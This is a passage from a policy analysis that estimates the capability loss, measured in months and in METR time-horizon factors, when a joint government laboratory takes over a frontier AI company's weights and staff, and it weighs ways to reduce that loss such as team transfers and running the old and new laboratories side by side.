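The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If the same margin applies to the figure of 3.6 months, the factor for nine months lies between about 4.8 and 6.9. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That hardly matters here, since an error that affects all the horizons equally cancels out when one is divided by another. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which is a possible source of bias.

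A factor of 5.7 in time horizon doesn't always mean the same increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The relationship between time horizon and ability is irregular from about 2 to 30 minutes. Frontier models are well past that range, so equal multiples should now be closer to equal increases in ability.

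Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google about real work inside the companies, at a success rate of 80%. For 1 September, the extrapolation put the length of task the best models could complete at nearly 27 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If practical ability grows that slowly, losing nine months would matter much less to a government that wants to use the models for ordinary work.

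METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. They suit someone with no background in the project, such as a new hire, whereas real work usually draws on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code and tacit knowledge. But AI research could be moving fast even if models were improving slowly on untidy work. When METR looked inside Anthropic, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) At the central estimate, losing nine months now is equivalent to losing 18 at the earlier pace, and the range gives 12 to 27.

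A joint laboratory could avoid taking sides in the argument between METR and Naam by reporting its estimate in months and giving the conversion separately, since the argument affects only the conversion.

### Loss against the past and loss against rivals

A joint laboratory that takes over a company's weights starts with the company's best model. Measured against the laboratory's own past, the loss is the time until it can train a new model as well as the old organisation could. In the example, that takes nine months, with no permanent loss.

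The laboratory is then nine months behind rivals who kept working. If it improves as fast as they do, it stays nine months behind, and their models' time horizon stays 5.7 times as long as that of its own models. It may well improve more slowly, because AI agents now do much of the research and its agents would run on an older model. At four-fifths of the rivals' speed, it would fall another two and a half months behind in the first year.

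If no one else may train frontier models, as under MAGIC or MacAskill's plan, the loss against rivals disappears. The 5.7 then describes only models that the world gets later than it otherwise would, and governments that joined to slow AI down might count the delay as a benefit. The loss against the laboratory's own past remains and could last longer, because nobody outside would be training people the laboratory could hire, and former rivals' know-how would fade the way Lockheed's did.

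Most real arrangements would fall between these two cases. If a treaty covered the American companies but left out one capable country, the gap would depend on that country's pace and on how far behind it started. A joint laboratory with a one-year lead could lose nine months and still be ahead, but one with a six-month lead could not. The member states would therefore need to estimate the lead before a transfer, and companies have reasons to exaggerate it.

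### What would reduce the loss

The analysts who moved with teammates are good evidence for moving whole teams. Baghai and colleagues found that inventors who had worked in teams were more likely to end up together again, especially if their joint patents had been valuable. Team inventors also did better when an industrial company bought their firm than when nobody did, but worse in states that enforce non-compete clauses, which keep colleagues from joining the same new employer. A company that enforced such clauses, or sued staff who left, could therefore reduce what a joint laboratory gained from hiring them.

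But a team that moves together can also leave together, and in the model this makes an empty group more likely. So the joint laboratory should add at least one outsider to each team early, before anyone decides to leave. Hoetker and Agarwal add that a team that moves together still has to adjust to new managers and incentives.

Kim thinks many acquired workers leave because they did not choose their new employer, so letting staff choose should raise retention among those who transfer towards the rate for ordinary hires. Some people will refuse, though, which reduces the gain. If 80% accept the offer and 88% of those stay for the first year, the joint laboratory keeps 70% of the original staff, compared with 67% if it had not asked. The main benefit of asking is that refusals come before the old laboratory has closed, when the people who refuse can still teach a successor and the buyer can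 still change the terms or call off the deal.

Running the old and new laboratories side by side until a new team passes the rebuild test would probably reduce the loss most. It would not change retention, but groups could recover while the old laboratory kept training models. If the old laboratory works at 80% of its normal speed for the nine months because some staff are busy teaching, the delay is under two months and the factor falls from 5.7 to about 1.4. The new team can also compare its results with those of a working laboratory. Fogbank's engineers could not make such a comparison, and the disk-drive makers lost the ability to when a competitor closed.

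The overlap would be expensive, because the states would pay for two sets of clusters and two payrolls. The old laboratory's staff would need a good reason to stay at a place that is about to close, such as a bonus payable when the new team passes the test. They would also have to teach the new team honestly, even though its success would end their jobs there. An agreed end date would stop the overlap from becoming permanent, but it would also weaken the test, since everyone would know that the old laboratory was closing whatever the result. It might be better to let the date slip only if an outside referee says that the new team isn't ready.

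The evidence for keeping the work the same is more mixed. Power Jets broke up when the government took away its engines, and Lockheed lost part of its experience when it changed the plane. But Baghai and colleagues found that inventors who switched to a different technology after a bankruptcy lost less than those who didn't. They warn that the people who switch may be the most adaptable. Inventors leaving a failed product also had good reason to change, which a team joining to train large models does not have.

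For a training team, the same work would mean using the same codebase and agents and, most importantly, starting another large run soon. If experience fades by 4% a month, a team that spends its first year on committees, clearances and building plans will have forgotten a good deal by the time its cluster is ready, even if everyone stays. The joint laboratory could rent computing power and have the team start a modest run in the first few weeks, though the resulting model might be of little use.
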